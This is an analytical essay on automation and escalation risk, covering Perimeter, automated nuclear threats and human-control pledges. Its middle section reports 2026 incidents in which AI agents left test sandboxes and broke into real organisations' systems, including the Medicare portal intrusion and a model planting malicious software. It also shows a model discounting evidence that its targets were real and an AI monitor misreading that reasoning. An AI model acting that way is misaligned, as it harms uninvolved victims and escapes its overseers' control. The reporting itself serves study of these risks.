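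Missile defence leaves much less time for such questions. *Integrated Technologies, Fragmented Governance* (Ariga, 2026) describes how a warning of a missile over the Korean Peninsula today would probably pass through automated processing, which combines data from several sensors, before anyone saw it. Automation makes good sense here, and intercepting a real missile harms nobody on the other side. The danger grows when software connects defence to attack, for instance by working out where a missile came from and sending the position to weapons that can hit the launcher. If the launcher belongs to a nuclear force, an attack meant to stop the next conventional missile may look like the start of a disarming strike.

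Efficient planning can do similar harm. Keating reports a scenario from Stephen Herzog, a specialist in nuclear non-proliferation, in which the United States tries to hit a Chinese target with a long-range, conventionally armed missile. The launch fails, and an AI battle-management system reassigns the target to a submarine just off the Chinese coast. The choice is excellent by the standards the system was built to meet, but it leaves China seconds rather than minutes to work out whether it is under nuclear attack.

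Automated cyber defence could produce the fastest loops because its actions reach the other side almost instantly. For example, one country's software might detect odd traffic from a foreign server and scan the server to identify the source. If the server belongs to a rival's air force, the rival's software might classify the scan as preparation for an attack and block all connections from the first country, including the channel that the two air forces use to announce exercises. Officers in the first country would then see suspicious traffic followed by the loss of that channel, and might reasonably conclude that an attack is coming. Every automated step would have been defensive, and the original traffic might have come from a criminal who had hijacked the server.

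### How Perimeter is thought to have worked

In these examples, nobody wanted the automatic exchange. But governments sometimes want the other side to know that a response will be automatic, or want to be certain that it will happen even if their leaders are dead. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, also known as Dead Hand, served the second purpose.

Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, give the following outline:

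1. Someone switched the system on, presumably in a crisis.
2. Sensors watched for the radiation, ground tremors and changes in air pressure that a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory would cause.
3. If they detected one, the system checked whether it still had a communications link to the Soviet leadership.
4. If the link was dead, the system assumed that the leaders were too, and transferred launch authority to a more junior official in a protected bunker.

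In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' version (*Strangelove redux*, 2019), three officers in the bunker would then launch small command rockets that would fly across the country, triggering the launch of all the remaining Soviet missiles.

The accounts disagree about how much the system relied on people. In the Bulletin's version, the officers in the bunker fire the rockets, which then launch the missiles, so the officers could prevent the launch by refusing. In the version Horowitz considers most common, the system itself fires the rockets, which carry an order to commanders who could still refuse. Horowitz leaves open whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed the system, but in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), he and Schwartz write that Moscow "actually deployed" it. Some reports suggest a version remains in service.

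Much of this uncertainty exists because Moscow did not advertise the system, a strange choice if the main aim was to frighten Washington. A secret system could still have reassured Soviet leaders. If a leader trusted it, he could respond to a doubtful warning by switching it on and waiting, instead of launching before the missiles arrived. In the pre-emption model, this would have reduced the disadvantage of waiting. The benefit depended on the system not triggering a launch by mistake.

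Perimeter required several conditions to hold at once, which protected it against simple errors. An earthquake would shake the ground without producing radiation, and a broken cable would do neither. But a war could meet some of the conditions even if no Soviet leader had died. An enemy that attacked military communications with conventional weapons or software might accidentally cut the link to Moscow, and a single nuclear explosion anywhere in the country would then meet the remaining conditions.

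### Threatening to let a computer decide

Perimeter was meant for retaliation. Schwartz and Horowitz asked whether an aggressor could use automation to make a nuclear threat more believable. A leader may balk at carrying out a suicidal threat, but a computer has no such reluctance. Nuclear threats are often compared to a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Switching on an automatic launch system is like throwing the steering wheel out of the window so that the driver can no longer swerve.

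They tested this with a story set in 2030. Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member, and Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his troops there. In one version, Putin himself decides whether to launch. In the other, he announces that an AI system will launch automatically if Russia's warning sensors detect a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. British and American intelligence confirm in both versions that the order is real. In the automated version, they also confirm that the system is on.

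In two samples of the British public, each person read one version. The second sample read milder wording that omitted the statement that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision. Members of Parliament also read the milder wording, but each read both versions, in random order. The table shows the effect of automating the threat.

| | Public, 2023 (800 people) | Public, 2024 (about 1,060) | MPs, 2024 (117) |
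|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance that Russia would carry out the threat | Up 12 points | Up | No difference, about 39% either way |
| Willingness to defy the threat | Down | Down, but not statistically significant | Down 9 points |
| Perceived risk of a launch by mistake | Up 13 points | Up | No significant difference |

In the first public sample, 20% strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 11% for the ordinary one. But support for defying Putin was between 42% and 47% for both threats. Automation did not make people see Russia as more threatening or want higher military spending, so it did the aggressor less political damage than Schwartz and Horowitz had expected.

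The results for MPs are the most relevant and the hardest to interpret. Automation made them less willing to fight, but no more convinced that Russia would use a nuclear weapon. Schwartz and Horowitz offer two guesses about why. The MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates because nobody can bargain with a computer, or they may have thought that voters would more easily forgive a retreat from an unprecedented threat. The MPs could also see what the experiment was comparing, and answering a survey has much less serious consequences than abandoning an ally.

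The experiment removed a doubt that a real government would have to overcome, since its rival might not believe that the system was on and that nobody could switch it off. Even when intelligence agencies had confirmed the system, the MPs put the chance of nuclear use at only about 39%, so many of them evidently expected the machine to fail or someone to stop it.

### What the added credibility costs

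A hypothetical example illustrates the tradeoff for an aggressor that automates its threat to use nuclear weapons if NATO intervenes. Suppose that with an ordinary threat there is a 50% chance that NATO intervenes, and that a human leader would then carry out the threat 10% of the time. The chance of nuclear use is 5%. Now suppose that automation lowers the chance of intervention to 41%, but the system always launches when NATO intervenes. The chance of nuclear use rises to 41%. If the system also has a 0.1% chance each day of launching on a false alarm, the total over a 30-day crisis is about 43%.

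The aggressor's chance of getting its way has risen by nine percentage points, and the risk of nuclear use is more than eight times as high. Nearly all of the added risk comes from the system working as designed. Better sensors would remove only about two percentage points of it. An override would remove more, but a rival who knew about it would have less reason to believe the threat.

The leader who switched the system on decided in advance that it should fire if NATO intervened, however badly he judged the odds. But he did not decide that it should fire in response to an exercise, so if it launches because it mistook one for an intervention, it is an unintended actor.

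The case for automation would be stronger if it frightened NATO far more than it frightened the MPs. In this example, automation would reduce the risk of nuclear use below the original 5% only if it cut the chance of intervention to about 2%. The survey provides no evidence of an effect that large.

### Would a military tie its own hands?

Horowitz responds to much of this worry by arguing that leaders and armed forces have strong reasons not to hand a launch decision to a machine. Leaders want to control escalation themselves, and armed forces want weapons that work and obey them. He quotes General Robin Rand, who ran the US Air Force's nuclear bombers in 2016, on why the new B-21 should have a crew: "I like the man in the loop". He adds that countries already plan for the possibility of losing a conventional war quickly, so faster wars need not force them to automate.

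Current American practice supports him. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) reports that AI for nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work. Work continues on uses such as protecting nuclear command networks from cyberattack. The players in Keating's game made the same choice about a conventional system. A few American writers have called for an automated retaliation system, but the Pentagon has not adopted the idea.

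The reply is weaker for governments that do not trust their own officers. Schneider imagines such a government building a dead hand to make sure that subordinates "will push the button". The reply is also weaker for governments that fear losing contact with their forces. That fear was the reason for Perimeter and the condition under which the players in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* turned to automation. Perimeter shows that at least one military was willing to automate much of the process of nuclear retaliation, even if it kept officers in the bunker.

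Below the nuclear level, commanders often have less choice. A ship's captain with a missile 30 seconds away can use automatic defences or risk the ship. Leaders may also be more willing to commit themselves in advance to an automatic response when the weapons are conventional. Keating describes a thought experiment by Horowitz in which President Kennedy, during the blockade of Cuba in 1962, programs American ships to fire on any Soviet vessel that crosses the line. If Moscow had believed the threat, it might have worked better than the real blockade. But Kennedy could not then have let a ship through while he looked for a settlement, as he did with the tanker *Bucharest* on 25 October.

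## AI agents and private infrastructure acting without state orders

In 2026, AI agents run by four American companies broke into other organisations' computer systems, including a government's. No state had ordered these intrusions, whereas a navy that programs its ships to return fire has chosen to automate that response. None of the intrusions happened during a military crisis, but they are relevant to crises because it often took months to find out who was responsible.

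### The Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI was running an internal agent, without the usual safeguards of its public models, on a research task about medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in the Australian parliament. Early on 19 June the agent tried and failed to get unpublished data from a national health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

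By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had recorded the intrusion during a review of billions of old test and training runs. It told Australia on 10 September by emailing an address for security tip-offs from the public. Nobody at the agency that runs Medicare noticed the message for a day and a half. The Prime Minister's office heard nine days after the message arrived, exactly three months after the intrusion.

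On 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber-intelligence agency, published a notice about the risks of AI agents, prompted by an OpenAI test that went wrong elsewhere. At the time, the government did not know that an agent had broken into one of Australia's own systems five weeks earlier.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September, after phoning OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. According to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), he said the company had taken "way too long" to report it, and that an inquiry would consider criminal charges and ask why Australia's security agencies had missed the intrusion. His deputy, Richard Marles, called the data "not particularly sensitive" and was more concerned that nobody had asked the agent to get past the barrier. Ministers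 were not confident they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed officials on 22 September, 12 days after its email.

Albanese also described the breach in a speech at the United Nations, according to Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (2026). Three other government systems may have been compromised, according to the headline. OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), where it called the episode "a new kind of cyber incident".

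Australia, a close ally of the United States, treated the breach as a matter for investigators and legislators. Nobody in the Australian government seems to have suspected the US government of ordering it.

### What the other companies found

| Intrusion | When it happened | When the company knew | When the victim knew | When the public learned of the company's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 11 September | 24 September |
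| OpenAI, Hugging Face | July | After the attack was over | Before OpenAI did | 21 July |
| Anthropic, first three cases | April onwards | 24 July | From 27 July | 30 July |
| Google, three companies | May | Late July | No date given | 18 September |

OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share AI models. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation, who said that OpenAI noticed only well after the threat had been contained and the FBI alerted. For a time, then, American investigators knew of a serious intrusion while the company responsible did not know it was involved.

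The disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three cases. Each began as an exercise in which Claude had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the connection open. Anthropic initially reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

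Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, assumed the company was part of the exercise, and continued. Claude Mythos 5 put harmful software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. An unreleased research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real.

On 30 July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, because the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. By September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, it had concluded that Claude's reasoning was biased towards that belief "despite considerable evidence to the contrary". Researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the original record with stronger hints that its surroundings were real, and it kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. The research model that had stopped usually carried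 on when they reran it, so it may have stopped the first time by chance. In August, while gathering records for an outside review, Anthropic found a fourth case, from January, which its first search had missed. A much wider search after that found no others as serious.

Google confirmed on 18 September that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the fictional company in the exercise had the same name as a real one, and that Gemini stopped when it identified its targets as real. Irregular, an outside firm that also built the evaluations in Anthropic's cases, supplied the tests. One supplier's error therefore affected agents from competing companies in similar ways, and an outsider could have mistaken the results for a coordinated campaign.

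Meta also disclosed, on 5 August, that its AI model had breached another company during testing, according to CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*. Meta said the incident was similar to those already reported at other companies, in a statement quoted by Deccan Chronicle's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026).

By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes one in which a model took 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website that OpenAI did not name. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had also taken over a German wiki, and Nolan (2026) reports in *Fortune* that the company confirmed this only after Reuters published the story.

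### If the network had belonged to a rival

Suppose two nuclear-armed states are in a stand-off over a strait. A company in one of them is testing an agent on a task about shipping costs. The agent can't find the figures it needs in public sources, so it breaks into a server that the other state's navy uses to schedule fuel and repairs. It copies some files and goes back to its task.

The navy's security staff find the intrusion two days later and trace it to rented servers in the rival country. They learn little from this about whether the state ordered it, because intelligence services rent servers too. Signs that an AI model carried out the intrusion would not settle the question either. Smith (2025) reported in *Fortune* that Anthropic had stopped what it called the first large cyberattack run mainly by AI, which Anthropic blamed on a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude.

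The staff will probably blame the rival government, and on what they know they would be right to. Say they believe there was a 20% chance that it would break into this server during the stand-off, and a 0.5% chance that a company's agent would do so by mistake. Say also that the traces are ten times as likely to come from a stray agent as from a spy service, perhaps because the intruder made no effort to hide. The odds are still four to one that the government did it. (These numbers are illustrative.)

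A denial would hardly change the 80% chance that the government was responsible, since a guilty government would deny it too. It would be much more convincing if a company came forward with its records before the navy had noticed anything. If a stray agent's owner always did this, and a guilty government staged such a confession one time in twenty, the chance that the government was responsible would fall to about 17%.

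In most of the 2026 cases, the company reported the incident before the victim noticed it, but only because the victims went weeks or months without noticing. A navy on alert would probably notice sooner, as Hugging Face did. OpenAI took up to 54 days to record the Medicare intrusion internally, about four times the length of the Cuban missile crisis. During that time, the American government could have truthfully denied involvement but would have had no evidence to support the denial. An agreement between governments to report such incidents immediately would not have helped, because a government can't report an incident that the company itself hasn't discovered.

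Early explanations may also be wrong. In the stand-off, the rival would have received Anthropic's account of 30 July as an official finding that the models had believed they were in a simulation. If Anthropic corrected this six weeks later to say that the models had explained away evidence against this, a suspicious government would take the first account for a cover story. The records also need careful reading. When Anthropic tested an AI monitor on the Mythos 5 case, the monitor concluded from the model's written reasoning that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed.

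Suppose the rival retaliates without waiting and disables the other navy's scheduling system. The rival's leaders consider this a measured reply. The other government knows it ordered no intrusion, so it sees an unprovoked attack on its fleet's logistics during a crisis and raises its estimate of *p*, the chance that a larger attack is imminent.

The agent would be an unintended actor here. Its intrusion influenced the rival's decision to retaliate, and the rival probably would not have disabled the system otherwise. No one with authority over that decision intended the agent to affect it. The agent in the Medicare case was not an unintended actor, because no decision that could affect escalation depended on what it did.

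Such a stand-off would probably usually end without fighting. States constantly spy on each other's networks, and they rarely respond to this spying with force. Erica Lonergan and Shawn Lonergan, in *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace* (2023), argue that cyber operations are poor tools of escalation, partly because their effects are limited and uncertain. When American officials discovered in 2020 that Russian intelligence had got into several federal departments through SolarWinds software, the United States responded with sanctions and expulsions. The most sensitive military networks are also separate from the internet. OpenAI says that it now blocks its models from the live internet during training and evaluation, which would have prevented the Medicare intrusion. However, agents that customers use for ordinary work often need to go online.

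But that record comes mostly from periods when neither side expected an attack within days. It also consists mainly of operations that states chose to carry out. A state can keep its spies away from a rival's missile-warning network because it knows how alarming an intrusion there would be. An AI agent looking for shipping costs has no instruction to avoid that network unless someone has written one.

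### When a company's act counts as a state's

International law is fairly clear about whose act the intrusion was. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the rules in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. A state is responsible for the acts of its own organs, such as ministries and armed forces, and of bodies that its law empowers to exercise governmental authority, even when they exceed their orders. It is responsible for the acts of private parties only in narrower circumstances, chiefly when they act on its instructions or under its direction or control, or when it later adopts their conduct as its own.

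The control test is hard to meet. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and armed the Contra rebels, but that their abuses were not attributable to it because it had not had "effective control" of the operations in which they took place. A company that tests its own agent for its own purposes is much further from state control than the Contras were. Regulating the company or buying its products does not make its conduct attributable to the state.

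A state can more easily become responsible by accident through adoption, which means accepting an act as its own. When militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979, the International Court of Justice did not treat the seizure itself as an act of the Iranian state, although it held that Iran had failed in its duty to protect the embassy. The occupation became Iran's act once Ayatollah Khomeini and other authorities approved it and decided to keep the hostages. A president who boasted during a stand-off that American AI had just breached the enemy's defences could inadvertently make the breach an act of the United States.

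A state cannot as easily deny responsibility for an AI agent's actions when its own testers, rather than a company, are running the agent. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions an incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August. The institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a cybersecurity test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online. Because the institute is part of the British government, Britain could not have said that a private company was responsible if the model had entered a foreign ministry's network. The lack of intent would have explained the intrusion but would not have prevented its attribution to Britain.

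State responsibility is harder to determine when contractors are involved. Suppose a defence ministry hires a company to map a rival's ports from public sources, and the company's agent breaks into a port authority. The Commission's commentary says that a state which gives lawful instructions to outsiders does not generally assume the risk that they will carry them out unlawfully. The state might be responsible if ministry officials were directing the operation day to day. The victim would struggle to tell which arrangement was in place.

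A state may also have duties concerning acts that are not its own. In the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), the Court held Albania responsible for damage to British warships from mines in its waters, because Albania must have known about the mines and gave no warning. Governments disagree about whether an equivalent duty applies in cyberspace. If one does, it depends on what the state knew, and in several of the 2026 cases even the company knew nothing for weeks.

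The law also limits retaliation. A victim may take countermeasures, meaning acts that would otherwise be illegal, only against the state that wronged it, and normally has to demand first that the conduct stop. If it targets the wrong state, it breaks the law itself. It may use force only in self-defence against an armed attack, and copying repair schedules falls far short of that. UN government experts agreed in 2015 that tracing an operation to a country's territory may not be enough to attribute it to that country's government. These rules would protect both sides if the facts were available, but in the hypothetical case the company that has the facts doesn't know it has them.

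### Using a commercial model for targeting

An actor linked to Iran used Claude to compile targeting data on US naval forces. The case involves a commercial American model and a shooting war, but it differs from the intrusions because a person chose the aim and used the model to pursue it. This was misuse, and Claude was not an unintended actor. Iran is responsible if the person was one of its naval officers. If the person was a sympathiser, Iran is responsible only if it instructed, controlled or later adopted the work.

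Whether Claude counts as an unintended actor could depend on the result. If Claude had wrongly listed a hospital ship as a destroyer, and Iranian commanders had fired on it for that reason, Claude would have been an unintended actor in Iran's decision, even though its user was hostile from the start.

Misuse also involves the company in the conflict. Anthropic can read its service's records and close accounts. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, says Anthropic shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners where appropriate. If a government's operatives lose their accounts and its plans then reach its enemy, that government may see little difference between the company and its home state.

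### Starlink in Ukraine

Armed forces depend on private companies for communications, computing and AI models. These companies can change the course of a battle by providing a service, refusing it or suffering an outage. Outsiders can't always tell whether a person or a program was responsible.

| Event | Who or what made the choice | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| No coverage near Crimea, September 2022 | Elon Musk | Musk confirms it |
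| Loss of coverage around Kherson, autumn 2022 | Musk, according to Reuters | SpaceX disputes it |
| Outage along the whole front, July 2025 | Nobody, because software failed | SpaceX confirms it |
| Cut-off of Russian users, February 2026 | Ukraine's government and SpaceX together | Both confirm it |

Starlink, run by Musk's company SpaceX, is a network of several thousand satellites that provides internet access through small portable dishes. Ukrainian forces came to rely on it within weeks of the Russian invasion in February 2022. That September they sent explosive drone boats towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol in Crimea, but the boats lost their connection and drifted ashore.

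Walter Isaacson wrote in the biography *Elon Musk* (2023) that Musk had secretly ordered engineers to switch off coverage near the coast. Musk replied that there had been no coverage there, and that he had refused an urgent Ukrainian request to activate it. Isaacson accepted the correction. Musk said that agreeing would have made SpaceX "explicitly complicit in a major act of war and conflict escalation", and Isaacson reports that Musk feared a nuclear response. Software enforced the boundary, but Musk made the decision, based on his own estimate of how Moscow would react. As the network's owner, he could do so without authority from Washington or Kyiv, and neither had given him any.

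Reuters reported in July 2025 that Musk ordered a cut in Starlink coverage during Ukraine's counteroffensive in the autumn of 2022, including in parts of the Kherson region. Its sources said that troops lost contact with drones and that an attempt to surround a Russian position failed. SpaceX called the report inaccurate but did not say which parts were wrong. If the report is right, this intervention was more serious than the one at Crimea, because units already in action lost a service they had been using.

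On 24 July 2025 Starlink failed around the world for about two and a half hours. The commander of Ukraine's drone forces said that it was down along the entire front, and some missions continued without video. SpaceX blamed a failure in the internal software that runs its core network. A Ukrainian officer who remembered 2022 could reasonably have suspected that Musk had ordered the outage, and a Russian officer who saw the drones falter could have taken the chance to attack. The fault was in ordinary software, not an AI system, but it shows how a technical failure can look like a political decision when the company has made such decisions before.

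The decision to restrict Starlink in February 2026 was more clearly a joint one. Russian troops had obtained dishes through third countries, and SpaceX worked with Ukraine's defence ministry to limit service to registered terminals. Many Russian units lost their connections. The Pentagon had also been paying for some of Ukraine's service since 2023, which gave the US government a contractual say it did not have at the time of the Crimean raid. Companies and governments can still disagree under a contract, as Anthropic and the Pentagon did over permitted uses of Claude.

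### Near the Chinese space station

In December 2021 China complained to the UN that its crewed space station had moved twice that year, on 1 July and 21 October, to avoid Starlink satellites. The first satellite had descended from about 555 kilometres to about 382. China said the second was manoeuvring continuously with an unknown strategy, which made its path hard to predict.

The United States replied the next month that its Space Command had not estimated a significant probability of collision on either occasion, and so had seen no need for an emergency warning. It also said it knew of no Chinese attempt to contact SpaceX or American officials beforehand. The two accounts are compatible, because an operator that can't predict a satellite's path will want a wider margin than one that can.

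SpaceX chose to lower the first satellite's orbit, as operators do when they retire a satellite. It is less clear whether anyone chose the October movements that worried China. Starlink satellites carry software that moves them without waiting for an engineer when the estimated collision risk passes a set limit, and this software may have caused those movements. Neither government published enough information to settle the question. If the software was responsible, it was applying a rule that SpaceX had approved, but nobody at SpaceX decided to make a crewed Chinese station take evasive action.

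The distinction hardly matters for legal responsibility, because space law departs from the general rule. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty (1967), which China cited in its complaint, makes states internationally responsible for national activities in space, including those of private companies, and requires states to authorise and continuously supervise those companies. The United States is therefore responsible for a satellite that SpaceX's software moves. It would not automatically be responsible for an agent that OpenAI's staff had set running, because no comparable treaty covers AI companies.

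### Data centres under fire

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began striking Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a strike near a third, in Bahrain, damaged it too. Amazon confirmed the damage, and customers in the region, including banks, lost services. Fars, a semi-official Iranian news agency, said the Bahrain site was deliberately targeted because such centres support the enemy's military and intelligence work. The Iranian state chose to carry out these strikes, but the explanation of why it picked particular buildings comes from its own side.

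Microsoft reported in *Defending Ukraine* (2022) that a Russian cruise missile hit a Ukrainian government data centre early in the invasion. Ukraine's parliament had changed the law a week before to let agencies move their data to commercial clouds, and much of it was soon stored in other European countries. This protected the data because Russia would have had to bomb a NATO member to destroy it. It also meant that commercial data centres in countries at peace were helping to keep Ukraine's government running.

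Companies can also cut off cloud services. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry after *The Guardian* reported that the unit had used them to store intercepted Palestinian phone calls. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced the decision. Again, an executive made the decision, this time openly and under the company's terms of service.

Attacks on data centres raise the problem that Acton calls entanglement, but with civilian users also involved. Under the law of war, an attacker may strike an object that makes an effective contribution to military action if destroying it offers a definite military advantage and the expected harm to civilians is not excessive. The same data centre might hold an air force's maintenance records and a hospital's appointments. If an attacker strikes it to destroy the maintenance records, the victim or the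 country hosting the data centre may think the attacker was targeting the hospital's data.

The attacker may not know what a data centre is running. Cloud software routinely moves work among neighbouring buildings to balance the load or avoid a fault. Armed forces usually keep their most sensitive data in dedicated facilities, but much of their routine logistics and personnel work runs on ordinary commercial services. A scheduling program may determine which building handles that work at a given hour, and so whether a missile aimed at that building hits anything military.

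## What human control means and what states have promised

Governments have mostly answered worries about AI in war by promising that humans will stay in control. "Control" can refer to several different powers, and an officer may have some of them without the others:

- Approval means that a system cannot carry out an action until a person agrees to it.
- Interruption means that a person can stop an action after it has begun.
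- Prior limits are decisions people made in advance about where, when and against what a system may act.
- Informed refusal means that a person understands the basis of a proposed action well enough to reject it for a good reason.

### Thirty seconds and one summary

Suppose an officer commands an air-defence battery near a disputed border. Her screen shows only a paragraph that a language model has written from radar data and intercepted radio traffic. It describes two strike aircraft that probably intend to attack, and recommends firing. She has 30 seconds to approve or reject the recommendation. The aircraft are actually transport planes that have strayed off course and not yet crossed the border.

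If control means approval, the officer has complete control, because the battery can't fire until she agrees. The US Defense Department has used a similar definition since 2012. According to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a person is in the loop if a weapon requires "human operator selection and authorization to engage specific targets". The officer authorises the targets, but it is doubtful that she selects them, since the software gave her only one option.

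The power to interrupt an attack gives the operator of a missile battery less control than it seems to. Suppose she has launched a missile that takes 40 seconds to arrive, and she can order it to destroy itself on the way. She will do so only if something changes her mind, and her screen won't show her anything new. The power to interrupt matters more when a human is "on the loop", meaning that the battery fires unless she objects. But if she has 30 seconds to object and is still reading when they run out, the battery fires.

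Limits set in advance could save the transport planes. If her superiors had locked the battery a month earlier to prevent it from firing across the border, it would not fire, regardless of what was in the summary or what she pressed. They could also have set that limit calmly, with a lawyer present. But a rule against firing on transport planes would not have helped, because the model had mistaken them for strike aircraft. Limits are most reliable when they depend on something the faulty software doesn't determine, such as a position on the radar or the number of missiles loaded, but they cover only situations that somebody foresaw.

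The officer can reject the recommendation because she distrusts the software in general, but she can almost never make an informed refusal, because nothing on the screen helps her tell a bad summary from a good one. Suppose, for illustration, that one summary in five is wrong. If she rejects 20 out of every 100 at random, she will stop about four of the wrong ones and 16 of the right ones. If the screen also showed the radar track, and the track revealed three-quarters of the errors, she could stop 15 of the wrong ones. In thirty seconds she has time to glance at a track that is already on the screen, but not to go looking for one. She also needs rules that let her refuse, which Strategic Air Command's duty officer did not have until June 1980.

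A minister could therefore truthfully tell parliament that a human was in control of this battery. Lyngaas, in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, reports that Pete Hegseth told American senators in spring 2026 that "we follow the law and humans make decisions". Hegseth's statement would also be true of the officer. Governments have not settled which sense of control they mean. *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025), a SIPRI paper, finds limited clarity on national positions and on the definitions of "human-in-the-loop" and "meaningful human control".

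### The commitments and their legal force

| Commitment | What it covers | Legal force | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working paper by France, the UK and the US, August 2022 | Critical steps in informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use | Political promise | France cited it again in 2026 |
| US Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | The same steps, for the President's decisions to start or end nuclear use | One administration's policy | The next administration restated it in May 2026, in different words |
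| Pentagon Directive 3000.09, January 2023 version | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | Binding within the department, which can change it | In force in May 2026, but the President ordered a rewrite in June |
| Political Declaration on military AI, 2023 | Military AI in general | Political promise | No announced American withdrawal |
| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Political promise | Neither government is known to have renounced it |
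| Section 1638 of the US defence act for 2025 | Nuclear safeguards, including how people carry out the President's decisions | Statute, but only a statement of policy | In force |
| UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, December 2025 | All nuclear command, control and communications | Recommendation | No nuclear-armed state voted for it |
| Geneva mandate on autonomous weapons, November 2026 | Autonomous conventional weapons | Commits states only to drafting | Two years of talks ahead |
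| Manchester Compact, November 2026 | AI in general | British proposal | No agreed text |

No treaty in force deals specifically with AI in nuclear command. The only two instruments that have domestic legal force are American, and neither forbids much.

### How the nuclear promises differ

In a joint working paper for the 2022 review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, France, the United Kingdom and the United States promised to keep human control and involvement for "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on using nuclear weapons. The Biden administration's Nuclear Posture Review, released two months later, used nearly the same words about decisions by the President.

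The word "informing" makes these promises broader than people usually assume. Satellite warnings, intelligence assessments and the options that officers present all inform a president's decision. Read broadly, the promise requires a person in each important step of that process. But the three governments have not published a list of the actions they consider critical, so each can decide for itself what the promise covers.

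The Trump administration's version, in its report for the 2026 treaty review, promises to retain a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the President's decisions. It drops the earlier phrase about all critical actions. The change may only be tidier drafting, and the Arms Control Association treats the new version as a reaffirmation. But a government could claim to meet the new wording with one person somewhere in the process, rather than a person at every critical step, as the old wording suggested.

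In 2024 a State Department official, Paul Dean, publicly asked China and Russia to match the Western promise, according to Thubron's *US seeks assurance from China and Russia*. When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met that November, they agreed to something narrower than that promise. They affirmed the need to maintain human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons", but did not mention what informs that decision.

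American law is also narrower than American policy. In *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, part of the annual defence policy act, the U.S. Congress declared that the use of AI "should not compromise" nuclear safeguards, including the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". "Execution" here means carrying out a decision the President has already made. For the stage before execution, Congress listed early-warning networks among the places where AI "presents opportunities", though it asked for particular care. The section sets no penalty for officials who violate its spirit.

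The draft defence act for 2027 contains a stronger rule. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee voted in June to prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The committee did not include a ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed a week earlier. The House's version is less detailed and leaves more to the Pentagon. By mid-October the full House had passed its bill, but the Senate's was still at the committee stage, according to Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*.

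India and Pakistan have made statements similar to those of the five older nuclear powers. India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, said in February 2026 that nuclear decisions "will remain under human control". Pakistan supports the principle and has urged the other nuclear states to endorse it. North Korea, by contrast, passed a law in September 2022 that provides for a nuclear strike to be launched "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers its nuclear command system. "Automatically" may refer to standing orders for officers rather than to a machine, but in either case the law is a form of pre-delegation, motivated by the same fear that led to Perimeter.

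### Russia and China in their own words

Russia accepts human control but rejects most of the terms other states use for it. In a comment to the United Nations, it called human control over AI-enabled weapons "an important constraint" and said that the person who decides to use force bears the responsibility. It opposed putting phrases such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements because international law does not clearly define them. The objection is convenient for a country that doesn't want new rules, but it is also correct. As the case of the officer shows, two governments could agree to the same phrase and mean different things by it.

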